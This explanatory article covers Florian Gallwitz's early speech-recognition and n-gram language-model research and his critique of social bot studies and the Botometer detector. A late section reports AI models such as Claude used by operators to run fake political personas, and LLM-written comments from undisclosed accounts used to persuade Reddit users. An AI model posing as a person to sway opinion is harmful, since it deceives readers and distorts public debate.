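# Florian Gallwitz on social bots, artificial intelligence and warnings of human extinction

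## Gallwitz's career and his work on speech recognition

Florian Gallwitz is a computer scientist and professor of media informatics at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria. The wider public knows him for his claim that research on "social bots" mistakes ordinary people for machines. His views on artificial intelligence (AI) are of interest because he spent the first part of his career building language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT, and later criticized what other researchers said they had detected automatically.

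### From Erlangen to Nuremberg

Gallwitz published his first papers in 1996 from the Chair for Pattern Recognition at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, where he also took his doctorate. The German National Library dates his dissertation, *Integrated stochastic models for spontaneous speech recognition*, to 2001; the Berlin publisher Logos released it as a book in 2002. By then he had moved into industry. *Language models beyond word strings* (Nöth, Batliner and colleagues, 2001), which he co-wrote, gives his new employer as Sympalog Speech Technologies. The university's research database lists the firm as Sympalog Voice Solutions GmbH, a private company in Erlangen.

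In these years Gallwitz worked on telephone systems that callers could talk to. In *Experiences with Commercial Telephone-based Dialogue Systems*, Nöth, Horndasch, Gallwitz and colleagues (2004) describe three commercial systems: the switchboard of a large German company, the film information line of the country's largest multiplex cinema and a football service for the Bundesliga. Most telephone menus of the time led callers through fixed questions, but these systems let them take over with a full sentence at almost any point. In *Telephone-based speech dialog systems*, Haas, Gallwitz and colleagues (2005) trace this work back to 1993, when the Erlangen chair opened its train timetable system EVAR to the public, and call EVAR the first system of its kind in the world.

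The publication database CSAuthors lists at least 31 papers by Gallwitz between 1996 and 2022 in its entry *Florian Gallwitz*, but none from 2006 to 2013. From 2014, the papers are mostly about computer vision. The Science Media Center, which puts journalists in touch with researchers, lists him in its profile *Prof. Dr. Florian Gallwitz* as professor of media informatics in Nuremberg. He held the post by 2021, when C3VOC's *Florian Gallwitz*, a speaker biography for a talk on social bots, used that title for him.

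### How a speech recogniser of the 1990s worked

A speech recogniser turns a recording into the most probable string of words. In the 1990s it did so with two separate models, which a single rule joined. For a recording O and a candidate word string w, the rule is:

w* = the w for which P(O|w) · P(w) is largest

The first factor, from the acoustic model, is the probability of these sounds given that the speaker said these words. The Erlangen recognisers used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of short states, with one set of probabilities for moving from state to state and another for the sound that each state produces. The second factor, from the language model, is the probability that anyone would say these words at all. Suppose a caller mumbles, and the sounds fit "at eleven" and "at a lemon" equally well. A language model trained on timetable enquiries gives "at eleven"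 a far higher probability, so the product of the two factors is also higher and the recogniser chooses "at eleven".

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and so can predict the next word. Çöltekin (2025) still teaches this definition in *Introduction to (n-gram) language models*, a set of lecture slides from Tübingen, although the technology has changed. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word given all the words before it. No training text is long enough to estimate all these probabilities, so the models of the 1990s used only the last few words. The usual choices were the two-word bigram model and the trigram model, which uses only the two preceding words, u and v. A trigram model estimates the probability that the next word is w by dividing the number of times "u v w" occurs in the training text by the number of times "u v"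 occurs.

Even this requires more data than EVAR had. Nöth and colleagues report that the available text came to about 60,000 words, because somebody had to transcribe every recorded dialogue by hand. It contained 2,300 different words, which can form about 12 billion three-word sequences, so nearly all of these sequences, including many sensible ones, have a count of zero. Because the rule multiplies, a single zero reduces the whole sentence's score to zero, however clear the recording.

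Smoothing is the name for the cure, which takes a little probability from the sequences in the training text and gives it to the rest. One standard way is linear interpolation, a weighted average of three frequencies:

P(w|u,v) = a·f(w|u,v) + b·f(w|v) + c·f(w)

Here f(w|u,v) is the frequency of w after the pair "u v", f(w|v) its frequency after v alone, and f(w) its share of all words in the text. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. Take some purely illustrative numbers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The training text never has "Frankfurt" after "trains to", so the first frequency is 0. But "Frankfurt" follows "to" in a fifth of all cases (0.2), and it makes up one word in a hundred overall (0.01). Then

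P = 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.061

The model now gives the phrase a chance of about 6%, and a caller who wants trains to Frankfurt can get through.

### What his own papers added

One of Gallwitz's 1997 papers, *Rational interpolation of maximum likelihood predictors in stochastic language modeling*, concerns this step and proposes a variant of the weighted average. The "maximum likelihood predictors" are the raw frequencies in the formula above. The variant found some use in the field. *Discriminative Estimation of Interpolation Parameters for Language Model Classifiers* treats linear interpolation as the standard method and rational interpolation as the alternative, and tests ways of setting the weights for both.

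In *Combining stochastic and linguistic language models for recognition of spontaneous speech*, Eckert, Gallwitz and Niemann (1996) built grammatical knowledge into a bigram model over word categories, so that the recogniser could still run in real time. They also switched language models during a call, depending on what the system had just said. If the system has just asked when the caller wants to leave, for example, the caller is much more likely to mention a time of day. They reported a significant drop in the word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong.

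A second paper of that year dealt with words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. If a caller asks for Rossau and it is not on the list of cities, the recogniser will, without special handling, choose a similar-sounding city. Gallwitz, Elmar Nöth and Heinrich Niemann had the recogniser mark such a word as "unknown city", which is enough for the system to ask a sensible question. To do that, it needs the probability that the next city will be one it has not seen before. They estimated this by counting the different cities in the training text from start to finish and measuring how fast the count was still rising at the end. Such a count stops at seven for weekdays but practically never stops for cities and surnames.

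The results were mixed. In a test with 132 unknown words, the recogniser caught 28% of them, and only 32% of the words it marked as unknown were correctly marked. Nöth and colleagues call these figures "rather disappointing". The word error rate nevertheless fell slightly, from 22.5% to 22.1%, because most of the false alarms occurred where the recogniser would have made a mistake anyway.

His main contribution was probably his work on phrase boundaries, the spoken counterpart of punctuation. "Of course not on Monday" and "Of course not. On Monday!" have the same words but opposite meanings. Earlier systems recognised the words first and then looked for the boundaries. *Integrated Recognition of Words and Phrase Boundaries*, a 1998 conference paper by Gallwitz, Batliner and colleagues, treated a boundary as one more word, with its own acoustic models and a place in the language model. This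 also improves word recognition, because the last word of one phrase is a poor predictor of the first word of the next. In the German data, 14% of neighbouring word pairs inside a phrase were new to the model, compared with 38% of pairs that crossed a boundary. An ordinary bigram model therefore often gives too low a probability to the word after a boundary.

Adding boundaries to the model reduced the word error rate from 32.6% to 31.3%. The gain was small, but the new system also ran very slightly faster than the old one, taking 18 seconds to process each second of speech on a workstation of the time.

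Gallwitz's doctoral thesis, *Integrated Stochastic Models for Spontaneous Speech Recognition* (2002), handles unknown words and phrase boundaries together in one recogniser. He stresses that all his methods learn from data, fit into any state-of-the-art recogniser without radical changes and run at or near real time. These are engineering goals, and he does not claim that the machine understands anything. When Nöth and colleagues consider whether a cleverer dialogue module could work out the Monday sentence from context, they put the word "intelligent" in quotation marks and point out that the speaker's intonation already gives the answer.

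### From trigrams to large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of parameters, which its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The trigram model in the Frankfurt example performs the same task, but differs from an LLM in nearly every other way. The trigram model relies on a table of counts, whereas an LLM's parameters encode similarities between words and between contexts, so an LLM needs no special repair for sequences that never occurred in training. It is also trained on many millions of times more text than the EVAR transcripts contained. Its developers then train it further on example answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions instead of just continuing a text.

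The length of the context may matter most. Rosenfeld (1996) complained that n-gram models (bigrams, trigrams and longer versions) are "blind" to anything outside their narrow window, so nonsense can score well if every short stretch of it looks normal. He also measured how much a single earlier word helps in predicting the next one. His measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for the next word. It was 83 given the word immediately before, 139 given the word five places back and 141 given a word a thousand places back. A single distant word is therefore nearly useless, although readers plainly use distant words together. The problem was well known in Erlangen, where Schukat-Talamazzini, Hendrych and colleagues (1995), in *Permugram language models*, tried to use distant words by running ordinary n-grams over rearranged versions of the sentence.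 An LLM uses thousands of words in combination. Someone who built trigram models knows an LLM's training task from experience, but that experience is a weak guide to what such a large network can do once it has learned the task.

### Classifiers, false positives and solar cells

Speech recognition is a branch of pattern recognition, as is the image work that Gallwitz took up later. The field's basic tool is the classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, such as boundary or no boundary, or intact cell or defective cell. A classifier can miss an item it should have found, or it can produce a false positive by wrongly putting an item into the category being searched for. Two measures of its performance are recall, the share of the real cases that it finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are real.

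Gallwitz and colleagues' recogniser detected phrase boundaries with a recall of 74.5% and a precision of 75.7%. The test recordings contained 768 boundaries, so it found about 570 of them and wrongly marked about 180 other places as boundaries.

Rare events are much harder to detect. Speakers often break off and correct themselves ("Monday, uh, Sunday the fourth"), and Nöth and colleagues describe a neural network that searched for the points of interruption using only the rhythm and melody of the speech. The data held 559 interruptions and 51,486 ordinary word boundaries. The network found 90% of the interruptions, but its precision was only 3%. On those figures it raised about 500 correct alarms and some 16,000 false ones, although it misjudged only about a third of the ordinary boundaries, because there were 92 of these for every interruption. The same arithmetic applies to any search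 for something rare, including automated accounts. Nöth and colleagues attributed the low precision to the rarity of interruptions and to the fact that the same pauses and changes of pitch occur in many places where nobody is correcting anything. A second program, which checked whether the words on either side looked like a slip and its correction, raised the precision to 77%, but the system then detected only 48% of the repairs, even with a perfect transcript and with all utterances containing broken-off words left out.

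In Nuremberg, Gallwitz worked on recognizing visual patterns. CSAuthors lists papers from 2015 on a cheap quadrotor drone that follows a person by camera and on a small humanoid robot that avoids obstacles as it walks. His best-known line of work began in 2018 with *Automatic Classification of Defective Photovoltaic Module Cells in Electroluminescence Images*, which he wrote with Christian Riess and others. The journal *Solar Energy* published it in 2019, and it is cited in later work on the same problem, such as *A lightweight network for photovoltaic cell defect detection in electroluminescence images* (2023).

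Electroluminescence reverses what a solar cell normally does. An engineer sends a current through the cell, which gives off near-infrared light that a special camera records. *Machine learning approaches for automatic defect detection in photovoltaic systems* (2024) explains that parts of the cell that no longer generate power stay dark. The image also shows microcracks too fine for the naked eye, but it cannot show how much power the module loses through them.

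Technicians ordinarily check such pictures by eye. A classifier can sort the cells instead, either into defective and sound or into several grades between the two; *A Comprehensive Case Study on the Performance of Machine Learning Methods* (2024) uses four. A false positive here is a sound cell that the program marks as broken. The same case study lists unbalanced data, with far more examples of one category than of another, among the reasons why it is still uncertain which method works best. Before the cells can be classified, someone has to cut the picture of a whole module into single cells. Gallwitz co-wrote a companion paper on that step, *Segmentation of Photovoltaic Module Cells in Uncalibrated Electroluminescence Images* (2018), which a machine vision journal published in 2021. The last entry in his CSAuthors list, from 2022, appeared in the proceedings of a conference on online disinformation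 and is part of his dispute with the researchers who count social bots.

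## The case he made against social bot research

### The belief he attacked

After the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, many news outlets reported that large numbers of automated Twitter accounts had swayed voters. One research team estimated that the accounts had shifted the vote by 1.76 percentage points towards Leave and 3.23 points towards Trump. Michael Kreil (2019), a Berlin data journalist who became Gallwitz's collaborator, traced almost all of these reports to three research groups. He objected that the estimate was based only on a correlation between hashtags and votes, which would also appear if people tweeted what they already believed.

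In November 2018 the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's federal states, called for an immediate requirement to label social bot accounts, as Gallwitz and Kreil recount in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an opinion piece of June 2019 in Tagesspiegel Background. In December the media reported a claim by Botswatch, a Berlin company, that social bots had sent 28% of the tweets about the UN migration pact. This story drew Gallwitz into the dispute. Botswatch had not published its study and would not name any of the bots.

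### The statement to parliament

Gallwitz made his case most fully in a written statement to the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI, which had sent him ten questions. In the statement, *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* (14 February 2020), he explains that his doubts came from his own work. He had worked on pattern recognition, which is needed to detect bots, and on dialogue systems, which include any bot that argues with people.

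By then he had spent more than a year looking for a single social bot. He read the published studies and found that nearly all the ones that counted bots made the same few errors. He also searched Google News in English, German and some Spanish for reports of bot attacks, and followed up many of them. In Bolivia, for instance, a wave of new Twitter accounts had appeared when President Evo Morales fell from power in November 2019, and people blamed bots. Gallwitz found that Morales's opponents had been sharing instructions on Facebook for opening a Twitter account.

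He also asked researchers, and experts who had testified in parliaments, for one example each, but none gave him one that he accepted. With Kreil he repeated a study of the German parties' followers using Botometer, an automatic detection tool, and checked 109 of the accounts it flagged. None looked automated to him. He also tracked down people who had been accused of being bots. The press had accused one woman during a Canadian election campaign, and she joked about it on her YouTube channel. Another was a retired Canadian who tweeted at an enormous rate under his own name and whose profile accurately summarized his career. Gallwitz also appealed to the public for examples. One tweet in December 2018 had more than 80,000 views, but he still had no example when he wrote to parliament.

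He concluded that misclassification fully explains the reported discoveries of social bots, and that such bots probably do not exist on Twitter at all, "certainly not" in appreciable numbers. The search is good evidence against networks of tens of thousands of bots, since somebody should have been able to produce one example. It is weaker evidence against a small, well-hidden operation, because Gallwitz mostly examined accounts already accused of being bots.

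He also argued that nobody could build a convincing social bot and that a crude one would be of no use. His example of the difficulty was Mitsuku, which had won an award as the world's best chatbot five years running. Its programmer had written 350,000 lines of code over 13 years, yet people could usually tell it was a bot after one probing question. Gallwitz argued that a bot for a particular political dispute would take weeks to develop, and by then Twitter users would be discussing something else. Crude bots that only repeat slogans would bore their followers and lose them, and so would reach few people. Anyone who wanted to sway a country would do better to hire witty writers. He thought that Twitter's ranking system was already robust against masses of accounts without real followers, but he gave no data for this.

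He advised the legislators to do nothing. He opposed a ban on social bots in election campaigns and called a labelling duty absurd, since people who set out to deceive would not label themselves. He argued that Twitter itself could best stop mass automation, with captchas, phone numbers and checks for duplicate tweets. He conceded that Twitter still carried many commercial spam accounts advertising pornography or cryptocurrency frauds, and that some of these were probably highly automated.

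The Bundestag commission's working group on the media partly agreed with him. Its provisional summary of September 2020 noted that the experts' statements differed widely. The group thought it highly unlikely, for technical reasons, that a bot could influence a political debate by constantly posting generated text, and it found the data insufficient to prove a real threat. The federal states still legislated, with a new media treaty in 2020. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) list this treaty and a Californian law of 2019 as products of the fear of bots. Kreil quotes a draft of the treaty that required a label on automated posts from any account that looks like a private person's.

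### Counting bots by simple rules

The best-known rule came from a project at Oxford. In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) called an account highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with an election hashtag, or 450 times over the nine days they studied. Only 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts did so, but these sent nearly 18% of the tweets. The researchers admitted that extremely active people might post this often and that probably not all of the accounts were bots. Their headline finding was nevertheless that "political bot activity" had reached an all-time high.

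One of Gallwitz's counterexamples is Johannes Kahrs, then a member of the Bundestag. According to Kreil, Kahrs sent up to 300 tweets a day, six times the threshold. The rule measures only volume, so a study that applies it without checking the accounts classifies Kahrs as a bot.

Kreil tested the rule on 306,954 accounts whose owners had proved their identity to Twitter. The rule flagged 4,475 of them (1.46%) as bots, and these had sent 30.7% of the group's tweets. Both shares are higher than those the Oxford memo reported for the election debate. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kreil counted all tweets, whereas the Oxford team counted only those with election hashtags, which made the threshold much harder to reach. Verification also doesn't prove that an account's owner types every tweet, and news organisations often automate theirs.

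The fact that some people tweet a lot doesn't show that the Oxford accounts were human either. The 20 most active averaged over 1,300 tweets a day, or about one every 66 seconds around the clock. It is hard to see how one person could do that without software. The rule is therefore a poor way to count bots, though it is reasonable to use it to choose accounts for inspection.

Another rule counted accounts as bots if their usernames ended in eight digits. In November 2019 the London *Times* used it to report an "army" of bots following Scottish politicians. But Twitter itself was adding eight digits to most new usernames, so someone named Hans Meier might become @Hans28345136. The rule mainly flagged new users who had not changed their default username.

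### Withheld data and credulous reporting

*The Social Bot Fairy Tale* describes what happened when Gallwitz and Kreil asked for examples of social bots. Botswatch gave none, citing data privacy. Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich, who had publicly warned of social bots, could not name one. Neither could the researchers behind a University of Duisburg-Essen simulation that was supposed to show how a few bots could tip public opinion. Tobias Keller, whose study had reported about 83,000 bots among the followers of German parties, sent four hand-picked accounts. All four belonged to German businesses, had nothing to do with politics and did not appear automated to Gallwitz and Kreil.

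In his online talk *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research* on 30 December 2021, Gallwitz made a stronger charge than before. He said that the researchers' methods were pseudoscientific and that they regularly tried to hide this by withholding their raw data. He and Kreil did have trouble getting data. By 2022, only one team had given them the list of accounts behind a peer-reviewed Botometer study. But this doesn't show why the others withheld theirs. Gallwitz had told parliament that some authors seemed fully aware that their "bots" were people, but this was his impression from their replies, and sharing a list of named accounts does raise privacy questions. In the talk, he was slightly more careful than before about the supposed bots themselves, calling them "almost exclusively" normal people.

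In his statement to parliament, he also accused the media of spreading the theory without restraint. The *Times* story fits that description, but other journalists mentioned the weaknesses. Motherboard's *Twitter election bots hide tons of reply spam behind boring themed accounts* reported the Oxford team's warning about very active humans. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, a guide for reporters, pointed out that the 50-a-day rule sometimes flags prolific journalists, though it still called the rule "generally right, workable and credible".

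### What counts as a social bot

Much of the dispute is about how to define a social bot. Gallwitz took his definition from *Social Bots* (Kind, Jetzke and colleagues, 2017), a study for parliament's office of technology assessment. He drew three conditions from it: the account interacts with users automatically, pretends to be a real person, and tries to manipulate opinion. He required little automation, and liking or retweeting by keyword would be enough. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count any account that is "totally or partially automated", whatever its purpose.

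Two cases from Gallwitz's statement show how the definitions differ. Daniel Schwerd, a former state legislator, used software to post links from a satirical magazine under his own name. Under the definition used by Cresci and colleagues, he is partly a bot. Under Gallwitz's he is not, because the software doesn't reply to anyone and Schwerd isn't deceiving anyone. Gallwitz also excluded a network of about 70 fake accounts that praised homeopathy, which BuzzFeed had traced to what was probably one person. The accounts were deceptive and perhaps partly automated, but they apparently did not interact automatically with real users. His definition can therefore leave out a covert campaign that most people would want to know about.

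Under the broad definition, his claim that there are no social bots was false when he made it, because his own statement mentions @big_ben_clock, an account that had been tweeting the chimes of Big Ben for ten years. His claim that every reported find is a mistake is also false, because some of the flagged accounts will be automatic feeds of this kind. His complaint that crude methods misclassify large numbers of people as bots still holds, and Cresci and colleagues themselves tell researchers to check a sample of results by hand and to publish their data where they can.

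Under his own definition he is on firmer ground, at least for Twitter before 2020. Cresci and colleagues reply that platforms have removed accounts which researchers had identified as malicious bots, and that in other cases platforms removed such accounts independently. A malicious bot that poses as a person is what Gallwitz was looking for, so these cases count against him, although a removal alone does not show how a platform established that software ran the account. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil condemned a whole field after testing one tool, and ignored detectors that look for groups of accounts acting in step. That is a fair criticism of the general verdict. It does not rescue the studies that relied on the tool. (Two of the co-authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped to develop Botometer.)

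The two sides disagree least about the influence of bots. Gallwitz told parliament that social bots were irrelevant to online debate. Cresci and colleagues write that there is no scientific consensus or conclusive evidence on how well bots influence people. That leaves Gallwitz's claim unproved and the stories about Brexit and Trump unsupported.

### Accounts run by language models

The technical half of Gallwitz's argument no longer holds. An LLM can discuss this morning's news without weeks of programming and without repeating itself word for word. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation with more than 100 fake political personas on X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook. The operator used Anthropic's model Claude to write the personas' replies and to decide when each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. This meets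 all three of Gallwitz's conditions, so social bots in his sense existed by 2025.

Later reports have cited larger numbers of bots. *NYT*, a Jerusalem Post report on an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes groups in China, Iran and Israel that ran thousands of autonomous bots on open-source AI. Moon (2026) reports in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* that X says it found 200,000 Chinese bots, about 200 of which posted against AI data centers.

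Other cases fit his definition less well, because text from an LLM does not make an account a bot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked network whose generated comments appeared on X and Telegram, but the company could not establish how they got there, and a person may have pasted them in. The same report covers a Chinese effort with thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of staff. The evidence was more mixed by June, when OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* described operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms.

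There is much less evidence of influence. The operation that Anthropic found had contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its posts went viral. The Chinese effort included a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the videos from it that OpenAI found on YouTube had fewer than ten views each. In the Russian-linked case, one prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on different accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI, which supports what Gallwitz told parliament about reach.

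*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that coordinated groups of such accounts could turn sporadic disinformation into persistent manipulation that adapts to its audience. More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still describes their full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

However, views and replies measure exposure, and someone can read a post without changing their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a secret experiment to measure persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members award a point to anyone who changes their view. For some months up to early 2025, they used accounts that posed as ordinary users and posted comments written by LLMs. In the draft results, these accounts earned points several times as often as people did. The moderators protested that nobody had consented,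 and the team did not publish the study. If the results are right, LLM-run accounts can persuade their readers, at least in a forum where people come to have their views challenged. Most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed had trouble finding such readers.

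## His test of studies that relied on Botometer

According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the great majority of studies that counted social bots relied on automatic detection, most often with Botometer, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media has run since 2014. Its developers, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, reported in *Botometer 101* (2022) that it received about a quarter of a million queries a day. If most of the accounts that Botometer flagged were people, much of this research mainly counted people whom the tool had mistaken for bots.

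### How Botometer scored an account

To score an account, Botometer downloaded its profile, its 200 most recent tweets and other users' tweets that mentioned it. It used these data to compute more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some describe the profile, including the length of the username, the age of the account and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the account's contacts and the timing, emotional tone and wording of its tweets, such as the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

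The program learned to interpret these numbers from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". The collections behind version 4, the one Yang and colleagues describe, held 37,575 bots and 26,442 humans. Nearly half of the bots came from a single collection of spam bots, while the collection named "political-bots" had 62 accounts. Many of the labels were people's judgments, and the developers concede that there is no agreed definition to check them against. Gallwitz and Kreil objected to an older training set, in which the largest group of "bots" was spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected these accounts had called them "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated. Version 4 no longer used that group.

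Botometer's classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree checks a series of the account's features and classifies the account as "bot" or "human". In the early versions, the score was the share of trees that chose "bot", so 70 trees out of 100 gave 0.7. Version 4 had a separate forest for each type of bot and one for humans, and it based the score on the forest with the highest confidence. The website shows the result on a scale from 0 to 5.

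To count bots, researchers still have to choose a threshold above which they treat an account as a bot. They usually choose 0.5, or 2.5 on the website's scale, but *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who spread fake news, lists thresholds from 0.25 to 0.76 in earlier work.

On its own labelled collections, version 4 gave a random bot a higher score than a random human 99% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar accounts. In their handbook chapter *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, Botometer's developers Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on one collection and tested it on another. Accuracy often fell sharply, and for some pairs of collections it was worse than chance. Fast Company Middle East describes an experiment in which other researchers nearly matched the accuracy of bot detectors by asking, for instance,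 whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". Such a question can only work because of how someone collected the data. Cresci and colleagues accuse that research of factual errors and flawed methods, but the developers' own cross-tests also suggest that a detector's accuracy can depend on the collection used.

### Accounts whose owners were known

Gallwitz and Kreil first ran Botometer on accounts whose nature was not in doubt. These were groups of real people and organisations, and openly declared bots. All the figures except those in the first row date from May 2019.

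| Group | Correct label | Share that Botometer got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress, April 2018 | Human | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress, May 2019 | Human | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | Human | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | Human | 12% |
| Female directors | Human | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | Human | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | Human | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | Human | 35.9% |
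| Bots run by *New Scientist* | Bot | 36% |
| Bots in the Botwiki collection | Bot | 60.7% |

The error rate for Congress fell from 47% to 0.4% in 13 months. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added its members to the training data as examples of humans, in which case the improvement would not carry over to anyone else. The high figure for dpa may have to do with language, since Botometer's language and sentiment features only make sense for English. Yang and colleagues recommend a separate, language-independent score for accounts in other languages.

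Independent researchers found similar problems. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts in two languages, drawn from three sets of verified bots and two sets of verified humans. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2020), the scores were imprecise, especially in a language other than English, and varied over time, so even a strict threshold misclassified some humans as bots and some bots as humans.

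Botometer's results on Nobel laureates and self-declared bots don't show how often it errs in an actual study. Gallwitz and Kreil acknowledged that a hand-picked list of laureates is not a sample of Twitter, and that a malicious bot would probably not behave like one that announces itself. They therefore examined accounts of the kind that published studies had counted.

### Accounts that studies had counted as bots

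Keller and Klinger (2019) had reported 83,000 bots among the followers of seven German parties, or 9.9% of those followers, up from 7.1% before the 2017 election campaign. The researchers did not share their list, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in May 2019. They downloaded the accounts of 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once and applied Keller and Klinger's unusually high threshold of 0.76. Botometer scored 270,572 of them, or 51.8%, above that threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the share would have been 67%.

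A fivefold rise in 20 months is not believable, and a change in the tool is more likely to be the cause than a change in the followers. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that results from different versions are usually not comparable.

To see who these accounts were, Gallwitz and Kreil sorted them by score and took every 2,500th, which gave 109 accounts across the whole range. They looked for unusual timing, checked which software had sent the recent tweets, and read the tweets and the exchanges with other users. They found no social bot, and no account that they considered a bot in any meaningful sense.

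Some of the errors were easy to explain. More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had tweeted only once. One of them, a follower of the conservative CDU, had asked Microsoft for help with an account in 2017 and never received an answer. Gallwitz and Kreil could reproduce the error at will by opening a new account and sending one tweet, which produced a score close to the maximum. Long inactivity also raised the score, although the tool was meant to find hyperactive propagandists. Six accounts had let a mobile game tweet their progress, and a local CDU branch often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram.

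The second study, by Dunn and colleagues (2020), dealt with tweets about vaccines, and here Gallwitz and Kreil had the original list of accounts. Dunn's team had scored about 5.1 million accounts and classified 197,971 of them as bots, using the 0.5 threshold. This was a fairer test for Botometer because every account had tweeted about vaccines, which excluded dormant accounts and most of those with a single tweet. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account classified as a bot, which gave them 132, of which 121 still existed. This time they also tried to identify the owners, using search engines, LinkedIn, photographs and the websites of hospitals and universities.

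They classed 116 of the 121 accounts as human-run, with no sign of automation. Among them were a nurse practitioner in New York, a former director at the World Health Organization, an economist at the RAND Corporation and the World Association for Medical Law. At least two had been counted because they retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog that contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation, and included a Dutch feed of research jobs, a hospital doctor who had used a commercial tweeting service and an account that retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy. None was spreading criticism of vaccines. Scaled up, the result implies that about 190,000 of the study's 198,000 "bots" were run by people. It does not overturn the study's main conclusion that bots had played only a limited role.

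Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies in which researchers checked Botometer's results by hand. Lu He and colleagues (2021) labelled 500 random accounts from the debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. Poddar and colleagues (2021) inspected 68 flagged accounts out of 675 and found one automated account, which shared articles from a personal blog.

Much of this evidence is older than the 2022 paper. Gallwitz and Kreil first published their work as a preprint titled *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, which NFDI4Culture (2023) dates to 28 March 2021. By then they had tested Botometer on the known accounts, and Gallwitz had reported to parliament the result for the 109 party followers. The 2022 paper adds Poddar's study, which appeared in November 2021, and checks from May 2022, when Botometer gave President Biden's two accounts scores of 3.8 out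 of 5.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms can be false when the target is rare, as with the interruptions in speech. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 accounts are bots, and that a tool detects 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the human accounts. It then flags 900 bots and 49,950 human accounts, so only 1.8% of the 50,850 flagged accounts are bots. A study that counts the flagged accounts would report a bot share of 5.1% when the true share is 0.1%. The assumed 5% is realistic, since Botometer flagged 5.8% of the accounts in the mask study.

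The same tool's alarms are much more reliable if bots are common. If 150,000 of the million accounts are bots, it flags 135,000 bots and 42,500 people, so 76% of its alarms are correct. An alarm's reliability therefore depends on how many bots there are, which is what these studies set out to measure.

Gallwitz and Kreil make this their main theoretical objection. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account with features x a bot only if

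p(Bot) · p(x|Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) · p(x|Human)

Here p(Bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, and the other two factors are the frequencies of such features among bots and among humans. Raising or lowering the threshold amounts to assuming a different p(Bot). Researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular reasoning and conclude that such a count could be reliable only if the features of bots and humans hardly overlapped.

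That goes slightly too far, because anyone who knows a tool's error rates can correct for them. In the example above, the flagged share is 0.9·p + 0.05·(1 − p), where p is the true share of bots, and so

p = (flagged share − 0.05) / 0.85

Putting in 5.085% gives the right answer, 0.1%. But when bots are rare, a small mistake in the assumed error rate changes the result a lot. A researcher who believed that the tool wrongly flags 4% of people, instead of 5%, would arrive at 1.3%, thirteen times the true share. Botometer's error rate for people ranged from 0.4% to 47% in the groups that Gallwitz and Kreil tested. A researcher would therefore have to measure the rate in each study by checking accounts by hand, which most of these studies did not do.

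### What Botometer's developers replied

Yang and colleagues answered without naming anyone. They wrote that some critics pick small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no detection tool is valid or that social bots do not exist. They called this cherry-picking and a strawman, used "in disingenuous ways". The charge is partly fair for the lists of Nobel laureates and news agency staff, but not for the two samples that Gallwitz and Kreil drew by a fixed rule from all the accounts Botometer had flagged.

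Yang and colleagues' practical advice is better than their polemic. They recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores in one group of accounts with that in another, instead of counting accounts above a threshold. Where a study needs a threshold, they advise researchers to label some of the study's accounts by hand and choose the threshold that works best on them, or at least to repeat the analysis with several thresholds. They show why with a sample of 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had sent a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but with a threshold of 0.7 the order was reversed.

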